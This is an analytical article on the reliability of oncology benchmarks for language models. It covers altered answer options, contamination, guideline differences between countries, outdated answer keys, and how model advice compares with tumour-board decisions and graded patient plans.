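A model's score depends on the wording, date and country of the test as well as the model's knowledge of cancer. Six models lost between 9 and 38 percentage points when researchers replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". GPT-5 scored 92.8% on an American radiation oncology examination but 75.1% on a Chinese question set, partly because guidelines differ between countries. Answer keys also go out of date, and a model can then earn marks for advice that doctors have abandoned.

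### Taking away the right answer

One radiation physics question asks which particles an electric field cannot accelerate: neutrons, protons, electrons or positrons. The answer is neutrons, because they have no electric charge. Researchers can replace "neutrons" with "None of the above", so the test-taker has to recognize that an electric field accelerates all three remaining particles. The physics is the same, but a model that has only learned to associate the question with the word "neutrons" no longer has that option.

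The question is one of 100 that Wang, Holmes and colleagues gave to five models from 2024 in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* (2025). Every model averaged more than 80% on the original questions. GPT-4o scored about 90%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 94%. That was higher than the majority-vote score of nine people working or training in medical physics.

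All five models did much worse when the team replaced the correct options. The article shows the drops in a chart, and its text gives an exact score only for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 17 questions that needed a calculation. Gemini got 24% of them right, about what guessing would produce. When prompted to explain its reasoning before answering, it got 68%, presumably because it now did the calculation and found that the result wasn't on the list. The same instruction helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 but changed the overall scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one point.

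In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same change to 68 general medical questions from MedQA, a widely used public set. They asked all six models to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
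| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text attributes three of these drops to different models than its table does, and only the table's figures match the counts of correct answers.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each got 63 of the 68 original questions right, but on the altered questions DeepSeek-R1 got 57 right and Gemini got 40. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Most of today's models also reason before answering, so their scores may well fall less than those of 2024 models.

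In the example Bedi and colleagues print, the original right answer was "Reassurance". A model that picks one of the remaining options recommends something the patient doesn't need.

Models also tend to pick one of the listed answers when all of them are wrong and "none" isn't on the list. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, took questions that similar-sized models had all answered correctly, removed the right answers, and tested eight models on them. All eight made many errors even with "None of the above" on the list. When "none" appeared only as an instruction in the prompt, most of the models gave the right reply less than 40% of the time. A doctor sets a chatbot much the same task by asking it to choose between three drugs when none of them suits the patient.

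### Is the altered test fair?

Removing the right option makes a question harder for people too. A candidate can often recognise the right answer without being sure that the others are wrong, but that isn't enough on the altered question. Many medical questions also ask for the best of several partly right options, so when the best one is removed, the second best may be a reasonable answer.

Bedi and colleagues dealt with this last problem by having a clinician check their 100 altered questions and keeping the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was correct. Wang and colleagues used a program to alter all 100 of their questions and describe no such check, although physics questions are more likely to have exact answers. The program also shuffled the options, so "None of the above" must sometimes have come first, with no options above it.

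Neither team measured how much the change would lower a doctor's or physicist's score. Bedi and colleagues tested no people. Wang and colleagues chose not to test people on the altered questions because "None of the above" was always the right answer, and human candidates would soon have noticed. Wen and colleagues expect people to do well on altered questions, but they didn't test anyone either. So although the falls show that some models are much worse than others at rejecting a list of wrong options, they can't show that models are worse at it than doctors.

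Even that comparison has a weakness, because "none" was the right answer to every altered question and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. Some of DeepSeek-R1's advantage could come from a greater tendency to reject every option, which would be a fault on a normal question. Testers could check this by adding questions where "none" replaces a wrong option. They could then give the same test to doctors, because the pattern would no longer reveal the answers.

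### Questions that a model has already seen

Memorization may be one reason scores fall when questions are altered. Developers train models on text from the web, where many examination questions appear with their answers. A model trained on a question and its answer can answer that question correctly without being able to handle a similar patient. Developers rarely disclose all their training data, and Wen and colleagues conclude that any public set of clinical questions has probably been included.

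Shuffling the options detects the simplest kind of memorization, in which the model has learned which letter to give. Wen and colleagues found that small models often failed after a shuffle, while large ones mostly still chose the right answer. But a model that remembers the wording of the right answer will find it in any position. Removing the right answer prevents the model from relying on that memory too, but testers then can't tell how much of the drop in score comes from memorization and how much from the harder format.

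New questions are a cleaner test. An experienced medical physicist wrote 100 new physics questions for *Evaluating Large Language Models on a Highly-specialized Topic, Radiation Oncology Physics* (2023). GPT-4 scored about 76%, above the average for the medical physicists who took the same test, according to the review *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026).

The team published its test, and by 2024 Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether any model had trained on it, so they shuffled the options. The best score had risen from 76% to 94%. Much of that gain is probably real, since o1-preview was much stronger than GPT-4, but some of it could come from training on the questions, which had been public for over a year.

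The 20 new clinical oncology questions that Longwell and colleagues wrote and the 50 that Rydzewski and colleagues used were too few to rule out a sizeable fall in accuracy. Testers would need about 250 old questions and 250 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 75%, according to Naqvi and colleagues' sample-size formula.

The new questions would also have to be as hard as the old ones. One way to check is to also test a model whose training ended before the old questions appeared. If that model also scores lower on the new questions, they are probably harder, and contamination isn't needed to explain the difference.

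### Six recent models that scored below 28%

A colorectal cancer study published in *Updates in Surgery* in July 2026 found the lowest recent scores in oncology. AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote 137 multiple-choice questions from China's 2023 guidelines and told six models to reply with a letter and no reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers out of 137 |
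|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27.7% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.3% | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16.1% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.3% | 21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.6% | 20 |
| Qwen3-Max | 13.9% | 19 |

Each question had four options, according to *The Cancer Exam That AI Failed*, an episode of Code & Cure, a podcast by a doctor and an AI researcher, so blind guessing would get about 34 right, or 25%. Kimi and Claude scored about the same. The other four models got 19 to 22 right. Guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 100 attempts.

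A model that knows nothing about bowel cancer should still get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain a score below chance. Either the model picks wrong options more often than it would by chance, or something is wrong with the test.

Some of the wrong options were easy to mistake for the right one. One question specified a short course of radiotherapy, and models chose the better-known dose for a long course. Another was about how far below a rectal tumour the surgeon should cut the surrounding fatty tissue. Models chose 3 cm, which could leave cancer behind, but the correct answer in the key was 5 cm. According to AJMC, the models had confused this margin with the one for the bowel wall.

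But tempting options are unlikely to account for scores this low, because two of the same models did very well on similar material. In November 2025, Qwen3-Max correctly answered 88 of 94 practice questions on digestive cancers for a Chinese radiation oncology examination, and DeepSeek V3.2 correctly answered 87. That examination also follows Chinese guidelines.

The ban on reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to explain the low scores either. The study cites earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 15% to 20%, but even 20 extra points would leave the best of these models below 50%. Zhu and colleagues also asked for a letter without an explanation, yet GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% and DeepSeek V4 scored at least 98.4%. The ban may not even have stopped the models from reasoning before they replied, as Code & Cure's AI researcher points out.

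The models also missed easy questions as often as hard ones, which is another warning sign. The paper presents this as evidence that models produce plausible text without applying clinical logic. But a model that knew even part of the subject would normally do better on the easy questions, so the marks may have had little to do with what the models knew.

*Performance of Next-Generation AI Chatbots in Gynecological Knowledge Assessment*, a preprint with a very similar design, found much the same in another specialty. It gave four models 70 questions modelled on the US licensing examination and also barred them from reasoning. They scored between 21.4% and 32.9%, again with no link between difficulty and accuracy. The older models that Bedi and colleagues tested scored between 81% and 96% on unaltered MedQA questions. Reasoning and contamination may have raised those scores, but probably not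 by 50 points or more.

The marking could be at fault. Neither AJMC nor epocrates' *AI chatbots struggle with colorectal cancer questions* (2026) explains how the team marked the replies or whether any question had several right answers. The prompt, as Code & Cure quotes it, asked for "the correct option letter", which suggests one answer per question. If some questions had two, a model that followed the prompt would have lost the mark on each of them. A key whose letters didn't match the order of the options would distort the scores more, because it would mark right answers wrong and could give the most accurate models the lowest scores.

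AJMC reports no significant difference among the six models, but a standard chi-squared test on the scores in the table gives a p-value of about 0.004. The team may have compared something else, such as average scores across the 12 topics.

The researchers also sorted the errors into wrong facts (65%), faulty reasoning (25%) and hallucinations (10%). But if the models replied only with letters, the researchers must have guessed these causes from the options the models chose. In one supposed hallucination, the model chose a wrong option that an examiner, rather than the model, had written. The option recommended a tumour-marker test for every patient, when only some need it.

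A fault in the prompt, answer key or marking is therefore a more likely explanation than a lack of knowledge about colorectal cancer. The 822 raw replies would probably show which explanation is right. AJMC presents the test as reflecting how busy clinicians use chatbots, but the doctor on Code & Cure reports never telling a chatbot to leave out its reasoning.

### When the right answer depends on the country

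Qwen and DeepSeek scored highly on the Chinese examination that radiation oncologists take for promotion from resident to attending physician, a senior post. In November 2025, a Chinese team gave four models 562 practice questions for this examination, in Chinese and in an English translation by a senior radiation oncologist. One radiation oncologist also took the test in Chinese, without books.

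| Test-taker | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.6% | 82.2% |
| One radiation oncologist | 81.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 76.2% |

GPT-5 scored almost the same, 75.4%, on the Japanese board examination for radiation oncologists. In China, two senior radiation oncologists tried to find out why it got 140 questions wrong in Chinese. They set aside 64 of these answers because the explanation was missing or too vague to classify. They attributed 33 of the other 76 errors to differences between Chinese and international guidelines, 16 to the use of Western statistics, and 27 to invented facts or faulty logic.

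Regional differences explain 49 of the 76 errors that the doctors could classify (64%), but only 35% of all 140. Giving GPT-5 credit for all 49 would raise its score to 83.8%, still below Qwen's. The other models might gain marks too, but the team classified only GPT-5's errors.

One question asked what share of all cancers arise in the head and neck. GPT-5 gave the American figure, less than 5%, even though the prompt for every model was to answer as a radiation oncologist preparing for the Chinese examination. The answer key has 5% to 10%, because some of these cancers, such as cancer of the upper throat behind the nose, are much more common in China.

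The team sometimes counted a clinical error as a difference between guidelines. One example is a question on radiotherapy after surgery for the earliest stage of seminoma, a cancer of the testicle. The Chinese standard is 20 to 30 gray (the unit of radiation dose), but GPT-5 recommended 40 to 45. The team says GPT-5 took that dose from protocols for high-risk disease or for treatment after an earlier one has failed. A patient with early seminoma would get at least a third more radiation than the Chinese maximum.

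GPT-5 would also be marked wrong under a Chinese answer key for choosing a treatment that doctors elsewhere consider good. The rectal cancer question that GPT-4 missed in the study by Longwell and colleagues was partly a dispute of this kind.

Translating the questions into English cut Qwen's lead over GPT-5 from 11 points to 7 and DeepSeek's from 10 to under 5, mostly because the Chinese models did worse in English. GPT-5 gained only one point, a difference well within chance variation, so language was evidently not its main problem.

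The Chinese models could have scored lower in English because their English is weaker or because they had memorized the Chinese text. The questions came from a public bank of practice papers, which Chinese developers are especially likely to have collected. The team searched online for copies of the questions and found none, which is odd for a public bank and doesn't rule out contamination.

The exercise book that Zhu and colleagues used gives more reason to suspect memorization, because DeepSeek V4's expert setting lost 23 points when they translated the questions into English. A model that understands radiotherapy shouldn't lose that many, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost fewer than five on the same book. A poor translation could also have caused the larger drop.

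These results don't show that Chinese models in general are better at Chinese oncology. The team tested only two models from each side, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast American model, came within four points of Qwen. The results also don't show that any model is better than Chinese radiation oncologists. Qwen scored significantly higher than one doctor, but another doctor might have scored ten points higher or lower.

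GPT-5's 92.8% on the TXIT is misleading for a doctor in China. The answer key is American, so a model would get full marks for an American dose or statistic, however badly it fitted the patients in a Chinese hospital.

### When the right answer changes

Correct answers also change over time. Code & Cure's doctor explains that the recommended age for starting colorectal cancer screening in the United States fell from 50 to 45 because more young people were developing polyps and cancer. If the answer key to an old practice question still gives 50 for someone at average risk, a model would lose the mark for answering 45 and earn it for answering 50, even though a patient who followed that advice would start screening five years late.

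A model that recommended enfortumab vedotin with pembrolizumab for bladder cancer would lose marks under a 2023 answer key, because cisplatin-based chemotherapy was then standard. The combination has since given better survival than that chemotherapy.

A few questions with outdated answers can put models in the wrong order. If 5 of the 100 answers in a key are out of date, a model with perfect, current knowledge would score 95%, while a model whose knowledge was perfect a few years ago but hasn't been updated since would score 100%.

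Near-perfect scores on older material can include outdated or mistaken answers that were marked correct. DeepSeek V4's expert setting matched the Chinese exercise book's answers on all but two of 1,053 questions. If the book contains more than two such errors, the model must have repeated at least one of them.

Old tests can also inflate models' scores because the research they cover is no longer new. Longwell and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worst on questions that depended on the newest research. As research ages, textbooks, reviews and websites repeat it, and later models train on that text. GPT-5 took the 2021 TXIT four years after the examiners wrote it, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions on trials published in 2025.

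Examiners can keep a question's answer from going out of date by naming a source and year. One question, for example, asked where colorectal cancer ranked among cancers in China according to a 2020 statistics report. But doctors need current information, and as the report ages, the question increasingly tests knowledge of past figures.

Testers can instead check the key against current guidelines before every test, as Kadoya and colleagues did when they removed outdated questions from the Japanese examinations. That makes a single score more meaningful but complicates comparisons over time. If testers correct a key in 2026, they have to re-mark models' answers from 2023 before comparing the scores, and they can do that only if somebody kept those answers.

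## Do better examination scores bring better advice on real patients?

Higher examination scores have not reliably brought better advice on real patients. GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4 on the TXIT, but it matched a German tumour board's decisions exactly as often as the older GPT-4o. Recent models often give good advice, and in a Croatian study outside specialists graded GPT-5's recommendations above those of the study's tumour board. But very few researchers have tested several models on both an examination and patient cases, so nobody knows how much difference a few extra points make in a clinic.

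### GPT-5's plans for 60 patients

GPT-5 scored 92.8% on the TXIT. Dinç and colleagues then asked it to plan treatment for 60 patients from 2025, whose records two doctors had condensed into vignettes. There were ten patients each with brain, breast, lung, prostate, and rectal or anal cancer, and ten whose cancer had spread. For each patient, GPT-5 had to recommend one plan, including the technique, dose and follow-up, and then summarise it in two lines. Four senior radiation oncologists rated the summaries from 1 (not clinically justifiable) to 4 (fully correct).

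The plans averaged 3.24 for correctness and 3.59 for comprehensiveness. For correctness, 41 plans averaged 3 or more, 14 averaged between 2 and 3, and five averaged about 2. Those five contained major errors. Three recommended the wrong radiotherapy and two recommended the wrong drugs.

Of the 60 plans, 19 (32%) averaged below 3, although GPT-5 missed only two of the TXIT's 49 questions on the choice of treatment. The two failure rates aren't equivalent, because a plan has many parts that can be wrong. Five of the 14 middling plans lost marks only for giving one of several valid options without a clear reason. Another plan lost marks for not specifying the number of chemotherapy cycles, which GPT-5 may have given in the full version that the raters didn't score.

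The lowest averages were for rectal or anal cancer that had come back (2.33), second courses of radiotherapy for lung cancer (2.54) and cancer that had spread to the brain (2.67). Each group had only two to four patients. In the first two groups, the plan must account for the patient's earlier treatment.

Dinç and colleagues didn't give these vignettes to GPT-4, so their study can't show whether the 14-point gain on the examination came with better plans.

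### What the raters' disagreement means

The four specialists' agreement on correctness was barely above chance (kappa 0.083), so it is hard to say which plans were wrong. For one patient with low-risk prostate cancer, GPT-5 recommended treatment. Some specialists considered this excessive, because guidelines also allow doctors to monitor such a tumour without treating it. Others accepted the plan because the patient had asked for treatment. A low mark from one specialist may therefore reflect a difference in practice rather than an error by the model.

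The raters' disagreement also weakens the claim that GPT-5 did well. The confidence interval for its average score, 3.11 to 3.38, accounts for variation between patients but not for the choice of raters, and four other specialists might have been stricter. However, this version of kappa counts a 3 versus a 4 as just as much disagreement as a 1 versus a 4, so the raters may have broadly agreed that most plans were acceptable while disagreeing about which were perfect.

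Hallucinations are a clearer case. The raters flagged one in 24 of their 240 ratings, but no two raters flagged the same plan. Any two raters therefore agreed about all 36 plans without a flag and, on average, half the time about the 24 plans with one. That is 80% agreement overall. If each rater had flagged a tenth of the plans at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so

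kappa = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11

Random flags would also have overlapped on about three plans. The actual flags did not overlap at all, as one would expect if one rater did most of the flagging and defined hallucination more broadly than the others.

One of the flagged suggestions may have been correct for some patients. GPT-5 repeatedly recommended 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. Three raters called this incorrect and one called it a hallucination. Dinç and colleagues say doctors use this schedule for osteoporosis but not in oncology. However, premenopausal women with early breast cancer received the drug on exactly this schedule in the Austrian trial ABCSG-12.

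### An examination in the form of cases

Specialists agree much more when the cases have settled answers. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Clinical decision-making for uveal melanoma radiotherapy*, gave 20 questions about melanoma of the eye to 50 radiation oncologists and three models. Twelve experts marked the answers, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.89.

OpenAI's o1 pro averaged 98.0 out of 100, compared with 91.5 for the oncologists, 82.3 for Grok 3 and 74.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Thirty other doctors copied the models' answers out by hand to hide which answers came from a model. The oncologists had just taken a 15-day course on the subject and could consult guidelines for up to five hours, so o1 pro's lead is impressive. Its lead was smallest in the choice of treatment, where it scored 24.1 out of 25 and the oncologists scored 23.1.

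But this was another written examination, with invented or anonymised patients and questions based on guidelines. o1 pro, the best model of early 2025, outscored specialists even when it had to write its own answers. The result doesn't show how it would do with patients for whom the guidelines give no clear answer, and tumour boards discuss many such patients.

### Matching a tumour board

*Clinical Accuracy and Safety Concerns Following GPT-5 Public Demonstration in Cancer Care* (Capobianco, Della Penna and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 with two older models on 100 patients whose cases the tumour board at University Hospital Tübingen discussed in 2022 and 2023. The study excluded atypical diagnoses and included 20 patients from each of five cancer groups: oesophagus, stomach, pancreas, bowel, and liver or bile ducts. Each model received the same case summaries and recommended a treatment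 in one or two sentences.

GPT-5 and GPT-4o each matched the board in 85 of 100 cases (95% confidence interval 76.7% to 90.7%), and the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched it in 79. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5 matched the board on all 20 oesophageal cancers but only 14 of the 20 bowel cancers, while GPT-4o matched it on 19 and 16. With so few patients of each kind, those differences could easily be due to chance. Either GPT-5 or GPT-4o could also be several percentage points better overall, because 100 cases are too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

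The measure may have been too coarse to detect an improvement. Two clinicians sorted the recommendations into nine classes, such as surgery, drug treatment and supportive care, and counted a match when the model's recommendation fell into the same class as the board's. If the board gave several options, matching any one was enough. A model could recommend the wrong drug, or the right drug at a dangerous dose, and still match. GPT-4's advice to give cisplatin to a patient with failing kidneys would have counted as a match if the board had chosen a different chemotherapy.

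Agreement usually falls when researchers compare treatments in more detail. *ChatGPT's Gastrointestinal Tumor Board Tango* covers GPT-3.5's recommendations for 115 patients with digestive cancers. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 17 patients in Mainz, Germany.

| Model | Broad comparison | Detailed comparison |
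|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Overall strategy: 83% | Exact treatment: 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Cure or palliation: 94% | Same first-choice treatment: 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Cure or palliation: 59% | Same first-choice treatment: 41% |

The figures for GPT-3.5 leave out the 19% of patients for whom it gave only general information about the disease. If those count as mismatches, its agreement on the exact treatment falls to about 53%.

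Some high agreement rates are also easy to reach. The Mainz board aimed for a cure in 15 of its 17 patients, so a program that always answered "cure" would have agreed with it 88% of the time. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, reports that chemotherapy made up 77 of the board's 107 decisions. If a match required only the right type of treatment, recommending chemotherapy for everyone would have matched the board 72% of the time, compared with the 60% to 70% that the models generally reached.

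### A mismatch need not be an error

Capobianco and colleagues conclude from the model's 85% agreement with the board that roughly one recommendation in six could be incorrect. The remaining 15% is closer to one in seven, and some of those recommendations may have been reasonable alternatives to the board's choice or even better than it.

In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the German guideline documents and asked it what treatment 30 patients should have after surgery. They compared both the model's recommendations and the tumour board's with the guidelines. The model and the board each followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases.

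The model and the board both followed the guidelines in 17 cases. Only the model followed them in four, only the board in another four, and neither in the remaining five. Someone who compared the model only with the board would have seen eight mismatches and might have blamed the model for all of them. In the five cases where neither followed the guidelines, the model and the board could have matched by departing from them in the same way. The model got a main part of the treatment wrong in only one case where the board had fully followed the guidelines.

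The sample of thirty patients is small, and a single surgical oncologist decided what the guidelines recommended for each. Researchers can have their reference answers checked, as in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), where oncologists reviewed both the answers and the marking.

A much larger study, *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model* (Erdat, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4's recommendations with a tumour board's decisions for 610 patients in Ankara. Three raters scored the match from 1 to 4. The average was 3.59, and 412 patients (67.5%) had a full match. Two oncologists then reviewed the 62 recommendations that had matched worst. One considered eight of them inappropriate and the other 16, and they agreed on seven. The remaining 45 were acceptable to both oncologists.

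That is a good result for a model that scored only 59.3% on the Turkish oncology board examination. But the researchers helped GPT-4 with the patient cases, which they didn't do in the examination. When it misread a case or seemed to be hallucinating, they corrected the case and submitted it again. They also told it when a treatment wasn't available in Turkey. The score of 3.59 therefore reflects how GPT-4 performed with help from people who could spot its mistakes. The two oncologists also reviewed only the poor matches, so they couldn't find errors that GPT-4 and the board had both made.

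Tumour boards also disagree with one another, and a study in Paris will measure how often. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes 100 synthetic cases. Two independent boards and six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, will give recommendations for each case. If the boards agree with each other in 75% of cases, a model that agrees with them in 75% of cases matches them as closely as they match each other. The investigators will count potentially serious harm separately, because a model that often agrees with the boards can still make dangerous errors. They expect to finish in March 2027.

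### When specialists preferred the model

Concordance measures how often a model agrees with the tumor board, so a model loses marks when its recommendation differs from the board's, even if it is better. Testing whether a model is better than the board requires grading the recommendations of both.

*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) compared large reasoning models with the multidisciplinary board at the University Hospital of Split in Croatia on 100 consecutive lung cancer cases. The models received the documents that doctors had prepared for the board, with only the identifying details removed. Some documents were incomplete or out of order. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the unlabelled recommendations from 1 to 5. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length,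 averaged 4.90 and the board averaged 4.14. In the other 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the averages were 4.79 and 4.34.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. GPT-5's figure is the average of separate marks for further scans, further laboratory tests and treatment, while the board got one overall grade. GPT-5 also got an overall grade for usefulness, which is fairer to compare with the board's. That grade was 4.82 in the first half and 4.50 in the second, which reduces GPT-5's lead over the board in the second half from 0.45 points to 0.16, and the confidence intervals overlap.

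The graders may also have recognised the model's writing, since its prompt specified fixed sections and guideline citations. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, doctors rated unlabelled answers to questions from their own practice and correctly identified the source of 78% of the experts' answers and 72% of the model's.

A study in Hyderabad, India, found a smaller preference for the model. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* reports that researchers put 106 patients' cases to a tumour board and, in parallel, to GPT-4 or GPT-5. The two agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Where they partly agreed, assessors preferred the model's advice in what works out at 21 cases and the board's in 14, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

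Models probably do worse on harder cases. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026) tested 14 models on 611 cases from tumour board meetings on YouTube, where hospitals are likely to post their more instructive cases. The best model scored 2.78 out of 5 for agreement with the boards' conclusions.

### Models in a working tumour board

In Mainz, the board saw the two small models' recommendations during its meetings, but only after making its own decision. It then changed its decision for one of the 17 patients because Gemma had pointed out an unexpected CT finding that nobody had followed up, a contribution that a concordance score doesn't count.

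The board's members also considered Gemma's answers potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings, and gpt-oss-20b's in 17%. Some of the errors came from misreading the records. One model mistook a biopsy for an operation that had left cancer behind, and the models sometimes ignored documented earlier radiotherapy. Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, which Buhr and colleagues used to keep patients' data inside the hospital. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they are unlikely to avoid them entirely, because the review *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* also lists overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening recommendations among the models' problems.

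### The same models on both kinds of test

GPT-5's results on patients cannot be compared directly with its TXIT score, because the teams in Erlangen, Tübingen and Split used different cases and scales. The results support the narrower conclusion that specialists find most of its recommendations acceptable, although a minority contain serious errors. Researchers would have to test several models on both the examination and patient cases to learn whether a better examination score predicts better advice.

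In *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether better examination scores bring better advice on real patients. They gave five chatbots 100 questions from a preparation book for a Chinese nursing examination and 33 questions about cancer cases. Two oncology nurses scored the case answers from 3 to 12.

| Chatbot | Examination | Cases (median) |
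|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT | 88% | 10.0 |
| WiseDiag | 85% | 10.0 |
| Spark-Desk | 84% | 10.5 |
| Qwen | 77% | 11.0 |

DeepSeek came first in both rankings, but ChatGPT fell from second to joint last, and Qwen rose from last to second. The correlation between the rankings is 0.05, or practically none.

This is weak evidence that examination scores can't predict performance on cases. Only the difference between DeepSeek and ChatGPT on the cases was statistically significant, and the nurses' agreement on correctness was moderate (kappa 0.47). Two-thirds of each case score was for clarity and conciseness, which have little to do with whether the advice is right. The cases came from a training manual, not from patients' records.

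On real patient records, a model can do well at one task and badly at another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with cancer of the upper throat, behind the nose. For each decision, they gave the models only the information doctors had at the time. GPT-5.1 scored 94.7 out of 100 on diagnosis and 94.3 on treatment, but 54.2 on staging, which means working out how far the cancer has spread. No model scored above 56.0 on staging, and all 30 scored lower on it than their own average across the six phases of care.

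GPT-5.1 scored highest in four of those phases, so its 14.6% on the Chinese colorectal cancer questions seems even more likely to result from a fault in that test.

Examination questions often state the cancer's stage. ESMO's rectal cancer question gave it as "cT3N1", and both sample vignettes that Dinç and colleagues published also stated it. A high score on such questions shows that a model can choose a treatment when given the correct stage. If a doctor gave the same model only the scan and pathology reports, it could misjudge the stage and recommend treatment for the wrong one.

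## What errors appear when a model must ask for information or write a full answer?

An examination question gives the candidate the necessary facts and lists the right answer among the options. Models score much lower on several 2026 tests that remove one or both of these aids. In one test, the best of nine models got 37% of guideline decisions fully right. In another, the best of 32 models scored 68% on blood-cancer cases in which it had to request each finding. Strict marking explains part of the drop, but models also recommend treatment before they know enough to choose it, and they leave out tests, warnings and parts of the treatment plan.

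### Acting before the facts are in

The largest of these tests, the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark from *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, contains 2,005 decisions. The team took 1,586 from 69 NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports on patients whose colorectal cancer had spread or come back. In May 2026, the team tested nine models on these decisions, the newest released that April.

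A guideline works like a flowchart, and each guideline item puts a patient at one of its branching points. The model has to go ahead with a treatment, move the patient to another part of the guideline, or stop and ask for missing information.

In one example, a patient has colorectal cancer that has spread, and the vignette omits whether the tumour has a *RAS* or *BRAF* mutation. The right answer is to test the tumour before choosing a treatment. If a mutation has left the RAS protein permanently switched on, cetuximab can't stop the growth signal, and the patient gets the drug's side effects without the benefit. Cetuximab must be combined with a BRAF-blocking drug such as encorafenib if the tumour has a *BRAF* V600E mutation.

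The examination question about the 61-year-old woman with colon cancer stated her *BRAF* mutation. It tested whether GPT-4 could work out what the mutation meant for her treatment, but not whether it could recognize when a result was missing.

A program marks the replies against an answer key, without help from a language model. For requests for information, it uses precision, the share of the requested facts that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key's facts that the model requested. F1 combines the two:

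F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that the key for this patient lists *RAS* status and *BRAF* status. In a simplified version of the marking, four possible replies would fare as follows:

- Chemotherapy with cetuximab is wrong, and the program records a premature commitment.
- A request for both results has an F1 of 1.
- A request for both results, kidney function and general fitness has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.
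- A request for general fitness alone has an F1 of 0, but it can still earn a "partial" verdict because the model was right to stop.

The table gives the share of items that each model got fully right. The two middle columns each cover one type of guideline item.

| Model | All guideline items | Missing information | Choice of guideline pathway | Colorectal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 24.1% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
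| GLM-5.1 | 32.5% | 16.1% | 2.7% | 33.8% |
| GLM-5 | 32.2% | 17.0% | 1.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8% | 16.7% | 2.7% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31.5% | 18.1% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2% | 12.9% | 19.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 11.3% | 6.4% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 13.2% | 0.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.8% | 6.9% | 10.0% | 19.7% |

All nine models failed to solve the same 845 of the 2,005 items (42.1%), and only 78 items were solved by all nine. At least one model solved each of the remaining 57.9%, but a doctor could benefit from that only by knowing which model to believe on each item.

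GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe or premature commitments far more often than the other seven models. The program recorded these errors at a rate of 20.6% of guideline items for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Gemini, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the others. Each rate adds the counts for two labels, and a single reply can receive both. Gemini received one label 158 times and the other 173 times, so the share of its items affected could be as low as 10.9%. The same overlap would lower the other models' rates too, so the gap between these two models and the other seven is probably real.

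Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was less cautious than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. It stopped to ask for further evidence four times, compared with 155 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

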